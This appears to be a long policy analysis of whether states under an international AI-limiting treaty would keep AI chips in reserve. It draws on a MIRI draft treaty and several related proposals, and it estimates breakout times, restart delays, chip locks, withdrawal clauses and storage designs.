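Both governments now prefer commitments they can reverse. Iran agreed in 2015 to send enriched uranium abroad, but the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council has repeated that the enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Diluting the 60 per cent uranium to 5 per cent would increase the enrichment work needed for each bomb more than tenfold, but Iran would still own the uranium and could enrich it again.

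## Why states might want AI chips in reserve, and what draft agreements allow

Iran kept its centrifuges partly so that it could reverse its concessions if the United States reversed its own. Governments that agreed to limit AI would also have to choose whether to keep their chips. No such agreement exists, but researchers have written a full treaty text and several partial designs. These differ on how many chips states could keep and who would decide when the chips could run again.

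The designs use two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total FLOP used to train a model measures the size of the training run. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a chip that can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

### A treaty text from November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full treaty text. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could cause human extinction. They want to halt progress towards it until researchers can build it safely, which might take decades.

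The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto.

| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
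| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Sets of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Governments have 120 days to bring them into declared, monitored facilities |
| Register of these chips | Governments update it at least every 90 days |
| Moving chips | Needs 14 days' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical staff |
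| Surplus or broken chips | Count as working until the coalition certifies their destruction |

The limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At a realistic speed, sixteen of these chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The training ban is strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used about three times that amount. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because better methods cut the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

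Large data centres could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models under monitoring. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would check that it stayed off. Those chips would then be in monitored storage, like Iran's centrifuges in Hall B.

The rule on surplus chips stops a government from writing off working chips as broken and keeping them elsewhere. A government may not even destroy chips without oversight, because inspectors would then have only the government's word that the chips were gone.

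The draft does not cap how many chips a state may own. The council may limit yearly production so that states can replace ageing chips and expand a little, but cannot stockpile enough to help them after withdrawing. The council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block such a limit. A state could therefore lawfully hold a large reserve, though the draft never calls it one. But it could not use the reserve for large training runs unless both powers agreed to raise the limit on training. Either country's veto would thus keep the chips from their main military use, whereas under the 1990 chemical weapons agreement the American and Soviet vetoes would have protected their reserves.

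### The case for letting chips exist

The main objection to the draft, which Scher and colleagues raise themselves, is that a country that kept its chips and then broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. They write that rebuilding might take "a decade or more" if states instead dismantled their chips and the factories and suppliers behind them. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the 10^24 limit in about three hours. Nobody knows how much training superintelligence would need, so passing the limit might not be enough to build it. Still, the breakout time of a state with many chips would depend much more on its researchers and methods than on its equipment.

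Scher and colleagues defend the draft as a compromise between what would work and what governments might accept, and concede that they may not have struck the best balance. Under the draft, people would keep the benefits of existing AI models. States would have a reason to join because only members could own chips without provoking a response. For safety, the draft relies on strong verification and on governments willing to enforce the rules.

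The second condition is harder to meet. In December 2002 inspectors promptly reported each seal that North Korea broke at Yongbyon, but other governments had no agreed response. The draft tries to make a response easier by gathering chips in known places, where other members could watch them and disable them if necessary. Schelling disliked nuclear escrow because gathering warheads in known places would make them easy to destroy. Scher and colleagues consider the same vulnerability an advantage in chips, since they want a violator to expect to lose them. A government that wanted its chips as insurance would consider it a drawback, because a rival could destroy them on the first day of a crisis.

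### What a reserve would insure against

The agreement's members would probably think first of the risk of a hidden project. Scher and colleagues believe intelligence services could probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding sets of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They also expect the United States and China each to assume the other is hiding chips.

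A government that hid 1,000 H100-equivalents would need a little over three years to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. A rival with 100,000 in declared facilities could do the same computation in 12 days, so in this respect a reserve would help the victim far more than in the earlier example with weapons. But three years of secret work would have improved the violator's methods, while the draft bans the rival's researchers from similar work. The rival might then have the chips but lack the skills, much as American engineers had the plans for a warhead but could no longer make Fogbank. The violator's lead could also grow if its AI sped up further research.

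A state outside the agreement would struggle to get enough chips to catch up. The draft presumes that members will refuse to sell it any, and the supply chain is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them. The chips members were already using to run older models would give them a large lead in computing, so they would hardly need a reserve. The American chemical reserve of 1989 was also meant to guard against states outside an agreement, and the condition for ending it has still not been met. A chip reserve on similar terms could easily become permanent.

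The best reason to keep chips is that the agreement might collapse. If one power walked out and resumed large training runs, a rival that had dismantled its chips and factories could be years behind, while one that had kept them could restart much sooner. A reserve might also make the agreement easier for the United States to accept. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan, and a reserve would preserve part of that lead.

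But the two reserves would probably be unequal. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. He thought China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending his government's export controls, so he had reason to stress the gap. If he is right, Chinese negotiators would have the same complaint that Russian politicians had about America's "return potential". They might refuse to join, demand equal ceilings on chips, or insist on building up their own factories first.

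Scher and colleagues worry more about factories than about chips, because an AI chip typically lasts a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing chips for many. They particularly worry that a country might join, build a chip industry with other members' equipment and then leave. Their draft therefore presumes approval for chip sales between members, but requires the council's consent for sales of the machines that make chips.

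Storing chips does little to offset the loss of economic use. Stored chips generate no revenue, while chips running existing models under monitoring still do. A government worried about this loss would do better to negotiate broad exemptions, which the draft allows for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Stored chips would become economically useful only if the ban ended while they were still worth running, which is plausible for a ban of a few years but not for one lasting decades.

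### Why answering in kind could add to the danger

After a violation, a state would use its reserve to do what the agreement forbids. Whether that makes sense depends on why it signed.

Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and they compare its danger to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, a state that answered a violation with its own forbidden training run would add a second AI that nobody controls, without restraining the first. Nuclear reserves differ in this respect, because a state that reloads its warheads can deter the state that cheated once each can destroy the other.

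Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. If a violator's AI project and a rival's each independently carried that chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19 per cent. Racing could raise it further, since each side would be tempted to skip precautions. Only stopping the violator would reduce the risk, and governments would need sanctions, a way to cut off its chip supply and, as a last resort, a way to disable its data centres. A reserve of their own chips would contribute little to that effort.

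A government might see matching a violator as the lesser risk if it trusted its own system more and thought it could finish first and then stop the other project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The case for matching is weak because it assumes that a state could safely build superintelligence, which it had banned for lack of a safe method. But leaders under pressure might accept that case, and chips in reserve would let them act on it.

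The objection is much weaker if governments mainly fear falling behind. If a violator's AI gave it better cyberweapons or faster economic growth, a rival could restore the balance by training a similar system, as a state does when it loads warheads to match a build-up. American officials mostly talk about AI in terms of falling behind. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable and said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

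| Risk | If the state fears falling behind | If the state fears AI that nobody can control |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden project | A reserve helps match the computing, less so the methods | Using it creates a second danger; finding and stopping the project helps |
| State outside the agreement | Members would probably be ahead without one | Cutting off the outsider's chips helps more |
| Collapse of the agreement | It helps, especially the state with more chips | It makes the race that follows faster |
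| Loss of economic use | It helps only if the ban is short | The same, and permitted uses are safer than a return to large training runs |

A reserve might also deter a violation without anyone using it. Fred Ikle argued that a violator must fear consequences as well as detection, and one consequence would be a rival catching up within weeks. A government that signed to avoid an expensive race could credibly threaten to build superintelligence in reply. A government that signed because it thought superintelligence would kill everyone could not, even though a violation would be most dangerous in that case.

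Two governments could also sign the same text for different reasons. Scher and colleagues welcome this, and point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, misuse and mass unemployment. But different motives would cause trouble over reserves, because a member worried about competition would regard its stored chips as ordinary prudence, while one worried about extinction would see them as the means of causing the disaster the agreement was supposed to prevent.

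### Limits set by breakout time

Another design, published online shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026, copies the Iran deal's method of working back from a target breakout time. It would limit models and chips so that a skilled and well-funded team starting from what is permitted would need two to three years to develop AI that can improve itself without human help, or AI that can help people make and release deadly viruses. Any estimate of breakout time would be uncertain, so the target is meant to give confidence of at least one year in practice.

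Under this rule, states could trade model strength against the number of chips. A ban that allowed a strong model and some number of chips might leave the same breakout time as one that allowed a weaker model and twice as many chips. Stored chips would have to count too, unless they took a very long time to restart. A government that insisted on a reserve would have to accept weaker models or run fewer chips. Counting stored chips would close a gap that Iran's stored centrifuges left in the 2015 deal.

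The rule would be hard to apply, though. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that inspectors can calculate a state's breakout time from its uranium and centrifuges, but that no mature science exists for predicting improvements in AI. The proposal also acknowledges that AI progress is less regular than enrichment, because each new model helps researchers build the next one. Two states could therefore look at the same chips and models and honestly disagree about how much time remained.

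The author thought in September that AI companies were only one or two years from fully automated self-improvement. If so, a freeze at the present level would already fall short of the target. The proposal therefore suggests deleting the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6, and lowering the limits again if somebody published a more efficient training method. But nobody can withdraw a model that anyone has been free to download, so the strongest of those models would set a floor on AI capability. If breakout time from that floor were still too short, only a cut in chips, including stored ones, could lengthen it.

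### Chips that another government can halt

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would build the rules into the chips. A secure processor beside each chip would check the instructions going in and out and block forbidden work, such as a training run above the limit. The chip would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. Members could update the rules as they learned more, but only if a set number of them agreed.

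*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions a stronger version, in which members hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt the others by withholding its key. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would give the council a related power to switch chips off remotely if it could not verify that their owner was complying.

Locks like these would greatly reduce the danger of an open dash, because the owner would have to defeat them before it could use its reserve. They would also make the reserve useless against the government that held the other key. If the agreement collapsed in a quarrel, each side could withhold its key, leaving both with unusable chips. The advantage would then go to whichever side could make new chips without locks sooner. If Bessent is right about Chinese factories, China would have good reason to refuse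 the locks. A key-holder might also threaten to withhold its key in an unrelated dispute, for example over trade.

Such locks are not ready for this use. Scher and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study, expect it will take two to five more years to develop locks that could withstand a capable government. They think technicians could then fit them to existing chips within one or two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, a chip reserve would need inspectors on site, and the owner could expel them, as North Korea did.

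### Four months' notice

A right to withdraw is another kind of insurance, and Finke's analysis of how an AI agreement should end is directly relevant to reserves. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a limit on training like the one in the institute's draft. He also assumes that they cannot halt one another's chips, so reputation is their main reason to comply.

In this setting Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the training limit. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

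The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months. A member that gave notice the day construction began would be free of the limit at about the time the outsider finished, and could stay ahead.

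Finke's notice period works only if a member has kept something like a reserve, with working chips and somewhere to run them. A member that had destroyed these would be free to train after four months, but it would first have to rebuild while the outsider was already training.

The same clause looks less reassuring if the departing member is the one the others fear. It could use the four months to assemble researchers and prepare its code, then begin a forbidden training run the day the notice expired. The notice might be the others' only warning, and it is much shorter than the year the Obama administration wanted with Iran. Finke himself would drop the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement could build frontier AI, partly because such clauses have caused disputes, as when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

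Finke also warns that a fixed end date would let developers who expected no renewal prepare for it. An obvious way would be to buy chips and store them until the limit lapsed. A cap on production would help prevent this.

However, stored chips could have a lawful use if an agreement relaxed in stages. Finke expects members to raise the training limit gradually, once they have met the conditions. They could bring chips back into service at each step, with inspectors watching, much as Schelling suggested rivals might rearm together. A government might accept a rival's reserve more readily if the chips were due to return to service than if the rival kept them only in case the agreement failed.

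### What the 2026 summits covered

Xi and Trump met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November, and talked about AI both times. Limits on chips do not appear in the accounts of either meeting. In Washington they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which they decided to call "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments did not make clear what would count as an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

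Before the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he wanted to discuss the incident channel and ways of testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The two presidents then agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. They also agreed on "minimum guardrails", but Trump told NBC that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

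Chips came up only as something the United States was trying to keep from China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. These controls restrict what China can buy but not how much the United States can build, so they give neither government a reason to discuss what it would keep under a shared limit.

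No government appears to have asked for a reserve of AI chips. That is weak evidence that governments wouldn't want one, since they usually make such demands only when a limit is under negotiation. The United States proposed its 2 per cent chemical reserve while diplomats in Geneva were working on a ban, and Rouhani ruled out destroying centrifuges during the nuclear talks. If the dialogue between Washington and Beijing turned to limits on computing, the two governments would probably soon have to decide what to do with the chips above the limit.

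## How quickly stored AI chips could return to use

An agreement that let countries keep spare AI chips would have to account for how quickly the owners could use them to break it. That would depend on how long technicians took to get the chips running and how long the chips then took to do the forbidden computing. The computing time is simple to calculate.

### How long the computing takes

Chips rarely reach top speed during training, and the treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It describe half of top speed as realistic but optimistic. An H100's top speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at half speed 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 4.9 × 10^19 operations a second. They would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days.

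The true times could be half as long if a developer can train with 8-bit numbers throughout, because an H100 processes them about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines an H100-equivalent by its speed on 8-bit numbers.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some much less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and said that Anthropic now wanted regulation of large developers to start at 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so others may need more computing for the same result.

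backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods because inspectors would be watching every set of chips large enough to use them. If strong models need less computing, more of the unwatched sets are large enough.

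Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the damage depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. He thinks Anthropic's largest models probably took more than 10^26 operations. If one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26, he estimates that an equally strong model would take about 10^26 with methods found since. The table uses his figures for the largest models and estimates by Scher and colleagues for two smaller ones that anyone can download.

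| Training run | FLOP | Time with 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement's limit for further training of an older model | 10^23 | 34 minutes |
| Draft agreement's limit for a new model | 10^24 | 5.6 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 22 hours |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | 28 hours |
| Upper bound for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 23 days |
| Fable 5.0, on Nesov's assumption | 3 × 10^26 | 70 days |
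| Anthropic's next large model, Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10^27 | 351 days |

A country would need only a small part of its chips for most of these runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. By that estimate, 100,000 H100-equivalents were 0.5 per cent of the total.

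### Five levels of readiness

Restarting the chips could take from hours to years. The table gives breakout times for a 10^26 run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, and assumes that electricity, staff and software are ready when the chips are.

| Condition of the chips | Time to get them running | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models under monitoring | Hours or days | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Switched off in their racks | Days to a few weeks | 1 to 2 months |
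| In a warehouse without power or cooling | Up to 5 months with a hall ready, 4 to 15 months without | Up to 6 months, or 5 to 16 |
| Destroyed, with chip factories still running | 6 to 11 months with halls ready, 1 to 2 years or more without | 7 months to over 2 years |
| Chips and factories both gone | Several years, perhaps a decade or more | About the same |

Chips that already run older models need almost no preparation to switch to other work. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait for rented chips at about zero, because the machines are already running and only the customer's program changes. A government that ended the monitoring could switch its chips about as quickly. Satellite images would show little change, since the site would be just as hot and draw about as much power as before. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify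 International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors would probably struggle to tell what a chip is doing from its power use, so they would need closer access.

Chips left switched off in their racks still have their cables, cooling and power supply. Returning them to use would take an estimated few days to a few weeks, a judgement based on the need to test equipment and replace whatever failed while idle. Switching chips off therefore adds little to breakout time, but it makes a breakout easier to see. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how infrared images and electricity readings could reveal a working data centre. A hall restarted after a year would show up quickly in both, unless the owner had found a way to hide the heat, for example by pumping it into a lake.

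The best evidence for chips stored in a warehouse comes from the construction of new data centres. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operations, which covers fitting out the building, installing racks and connecting the network. Elon Musk's company xAI was faster, building its Colossus 1 site in Memphis from scratch in 122 days, according to *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). In an emergency, a country with an empty hall and working power and cooling could probably bring stored chips into use even faster.

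A country with no data hall would usually take longer than xAI did. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI's next site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while other large clusters took around 15 months. Sites that grew to a gigawatt took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

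If a country had destroyed its chips, it could buy or seize new ones as long as the factories were working. Epoch AI puts the wait for a large purchase at about half a year, and installation could add up to five months. Production would hardly slow it down. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, shipping 100,000 would take less than five days.

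Production is also growing. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A destroyed stockpile could therefore be replaced faster each year, unless the agreement also limits production. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so China would need much longer to replace destroyed chips from its own factories.

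Only the loss of its chip factories would delay a country's breakout for years, whatever else it kept. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes two years. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says that adding manufacturing capacity takes years even now, when demand is intense and every supplier is in business. If the suppliers had also gone, a decade would be plausible, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

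As long as chip factories keep working and data halls are ready, destroying chips delays a rebuild by only about six months more than moving them to a warehouse. These estimates also suggest that an agreement should count empty halls with power and cooling, as well as chips. Such halls resemble the 50 empty missile silos that the US Air Force keeps in working order.

### Power, staff, models and methods

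Electricity could delay a restart for longer than the chips would. Colossus 1 draws about 300 megawatts, and a utility might give a closed site's share of the grid to other customers. Epoch AI allows two to three years for a data centre so large that it needs its own power plant. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conclude from a financial model that the wait for power affects a data centre's returns more than electricity prices or taxes do. Unlike companies, however, governments could cut off power to factories or homes in an emergency to supply the chips.

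A short agreement would leave most of the skilled staff in place, since they could keep running older models. After ten years, fewer people would have experience with large training runs. Written records would probably help more with software than they did with Fogbank, but nobody knows how much practical skill a large run requires.

Trained models are also a reserve, because a country that keeps a model's weights (the numbers set by training) can train the model further without repeating the original run. The draft agreement sets a lower limit on this further training than on original runs, but 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass it in about half an hour. Copies of the weights would be harder for inspectors to find than a hall of chips, because they fit on ordinary storage drives.

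Limits on a model's quality would have gaps too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure ignores the second stage, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A government could keep a model that met such a limit and later use stored chips to improve it.

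Better methods shorten the computing time itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that takes 23 days now would take about eight days next year and under three the year after. The draft's ban on research is meant to slow this progress. Methods also differ between countries. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so equal numbers of chips would not give equal breakout times.

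Much of this preparation could happen during the restart, and some could be done secretly beforehand because code and training data take up almost no floor space. Parties to an agreement that relied on chips alone should therefore treat the times in the table as the shortest they might face.

### Equal and unequal stores

In the earlier weapons example, a first mover's lead equalled the rate at which it could load its reserve multiplied by its rival's reaction time. The same formula applies to stored chips until they run out. If a country can restart 200,000 H100-equivalents a month and its rival takes two months to react, the country leads by 400,000 when the rival begins.

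Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how unequal the stores would be. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Those shares of the world total at the end of 2025 come to about 14 million and 2 million H100-equivalents. The gap is widening, since the United States took 78 per cent of new computing power in the first half of 2026 (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

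Suppose two equally skilled countries each want to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Each keeps its chips beside halls that are ready for them and can return a tenth of its stockpile to use every month. The table shows days since the first mover started.

| Stores and first mover | Reaction lag | First mover's chips running when the rival starts | First mover finishes | Rival finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
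| 2 million each | 2 months | 400,000 | Day 26 | Day 86 |
| 2 million each | Half a month | 100,000 | Day 26 | Day 41 |
| US 14 million, China 2 million; US first | 2 months | 2.8 million | Day 10 | Day 86 |
| Same stores; US first | Half a month | 700,000 | Day 10 | Day 41 |
| Same stores; China first | 2 months | 400,000 | Day 26 | Day 70 |
| Same stores; China first | Half a month | 100,000 | Day 26 | Day 25 |

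If both countries store the same number of chips, the rival finishes later than the first mover by exactly the time it took to react, however fast both can restart. With unequal stores, quick detection mainly helps the country with more chips. If the United States notices a Chinese restart within half a month, it can finish at about the same time as China, but China would still finish a month behind if it noticed an American restart just as quickly. Chinese negotiators could reasonably say that better monitoring didn't solve their problem and ask for equal stores. To match China's store of 2 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have to give up about 12 million.

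With a two-month lag, China finishes its run before the United States starts, despite having one-seventh of the chips. A small country's chip reserve could worry a much larger country because it only has to be large enough for one dangerous training run, whereas a warhead reserve has to be large to change the balance against a big arsenal.

The numbers are based on the assumption that the chips start working as soon as the restart begins. If installation delayed both countries by four months, the gaps between them would stay the same, but a rival that reacted after two months would have begun its own installation before the first mover's chips had done any computing. Other governments could use those months to negotiate or impose sanctions. In 2003 they had about six months while North Korea reprocessed its fuel rods, but did little with that time.

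If the chips were only switched off in their racks, the formula would stop being useful, because the owner could restart them all well within the lag. In theory, 2 million H100-equivalents could do 10^26 FLOP in little more than a day, but a single run would probably not use that many chips efficiently, especially across several sites.

Negotiators would also have to agree on how many chips each side has at the start. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. If 660,000 H100-equivalents stayed hidden, they could do 10^26 FLOP in three and a half days. Inspectors might therefore verify every declared chip and still miss enough for a breakout.

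A ceiling on stored chips would have to limit their computing power as well as their number. 何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but 10 per cent of the computing power, because it uses slower chips. Equal numbers of stored chips would therefore leave China with the weaker reserve.

### What different kinds of storage would add

Idle chips are expensive to own. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a year's delay in opening a 100-megawatt American data centre costs more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its value. Idling a finished site would probably cost more, because its owner has already paid for the equipment. Stored chips also lose value quickly as new ones improve. According to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing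 power grew only 2.6 times.

| Design | What it adds to breakout time | Main cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Slow network links between small groups of chips | Days to weeks | Little, since the chips can still run existing models |
| Chips in a warehouse, away from power and cooling | Up to 5 months, more without a hall | All income from the chips |
| Chips in a third country | Transport and installation, plus however long the host delays | Income, and dependence on the host |
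| Locks that need another country's key | The time needed to break them | The reserve may be useless after a quarrel |
| Several smaller sites | Little or nothing | More inspections |
| A ceiling that falls every year | Grows only if the ceiling falls faster than methods improve | Scrapped chips |

The least burdensome design for the owner slows the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while running a finished model requires much less traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to the outside. These chips could answer users' questions but could not train efficiently. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to see the owner's code.

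This would work well as a tripwire, though the owner could expel the inspectors and reconnect the cables. Better methods for training across slow links would also weaken it. Scher and Thiergart already worry that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together.

Moving chips to a warehouse delays their return to use by months, and the delay is hard to shorten unnoticed because the warehouse lacks power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI locates data centres partly by their chillers, which are difficult to hide. An agreement could require the owner to store the chillers and transformers far from the chips, so that outsiders could watch for the delivery of either. But an attacker could then disable the reserve by destroying only one of its parts, a problem Schelling saw in strategic escrow.

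Storing chips in a third country would give the owner's rivals a further warning, since the chips would have to cross a border to return. Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs data to spot unusual movements of AI hardware. Transport would take days, as 100,000 H100s are small enough to fly. The main delay would come from the host, which might refuse to release the chips. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad in 2015, but it was selling the uranium and could make more. A country that relied on stored chips as insurance against the collapse of an agreement would want a host that would release them even when relations were at their worst, while its rival would want a host that would refuse.

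The host would also take on some risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. A warehouse full of another country's reserve chips might be an even more tempting target, since attacking it would not interrupt services for the host's citizens.

Joint locks could add the most time if they worked, but nobody knows how long a capable government would need to break one. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years before fitting it to existing chips. The main weakness of locks that report a chip's location is the secret code inside the chip, because anyone who extracts it can fake the location. The notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest that less secure locks might be available within months, and these could be good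 enough for chips that inspectors also visit.

Storing the chips in a few places would expose them to a first strike by a country planning its own breakout. The attacker could disable them without hitting the chips themselves, by destroying the transformers or chillers that a data centre needs to run. In the example above, an American attack that disabled China's store on the first day would leave China with nothing it could restart, however short its reaction lag.

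The United States has more chips to lose than China, and more of them are in very large sites. According to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and only three of the 60 largest are in China. Spreading a reserve over more sites would protect it, but if the sites were too small, inspectors might lose track of them. Ten stores of 10,000 H100-equivalents each would be harder to destroy than one store of 100,000, and intelligence services could probably still find them.

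A falling ceiling would also slow breakout, since fewer chips take longer to complete a run. Chips wear out within a few years, so countries could meet part of the reduction by not replacing them. But if the FLOP needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the ceiling must fall at the same rate just to keep breakout time constant. A store of 100,000 chips would have to shrink to about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. If the ceiling fell by only 20 per cent a year, breakout time would drop from 23 days to about ten after one year and four after two.

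Even without better training methods, cuts alone would have to be very deep to give a year's warning. A country could keep only about 6,400 H100-equivalents, or one in 2,200 of those the United States had at the end of 2025, if a run of 10^26 FLOP were to take a year at half speed. It would be easier to lengthen the restart by keeping chips in warehouses, limiting the number of powered halls and capping chip production. Serving today's users would take far more than 6,400 chips, so the chips still running older models would need slow network links and on-site inspectors to guard against their use in training.
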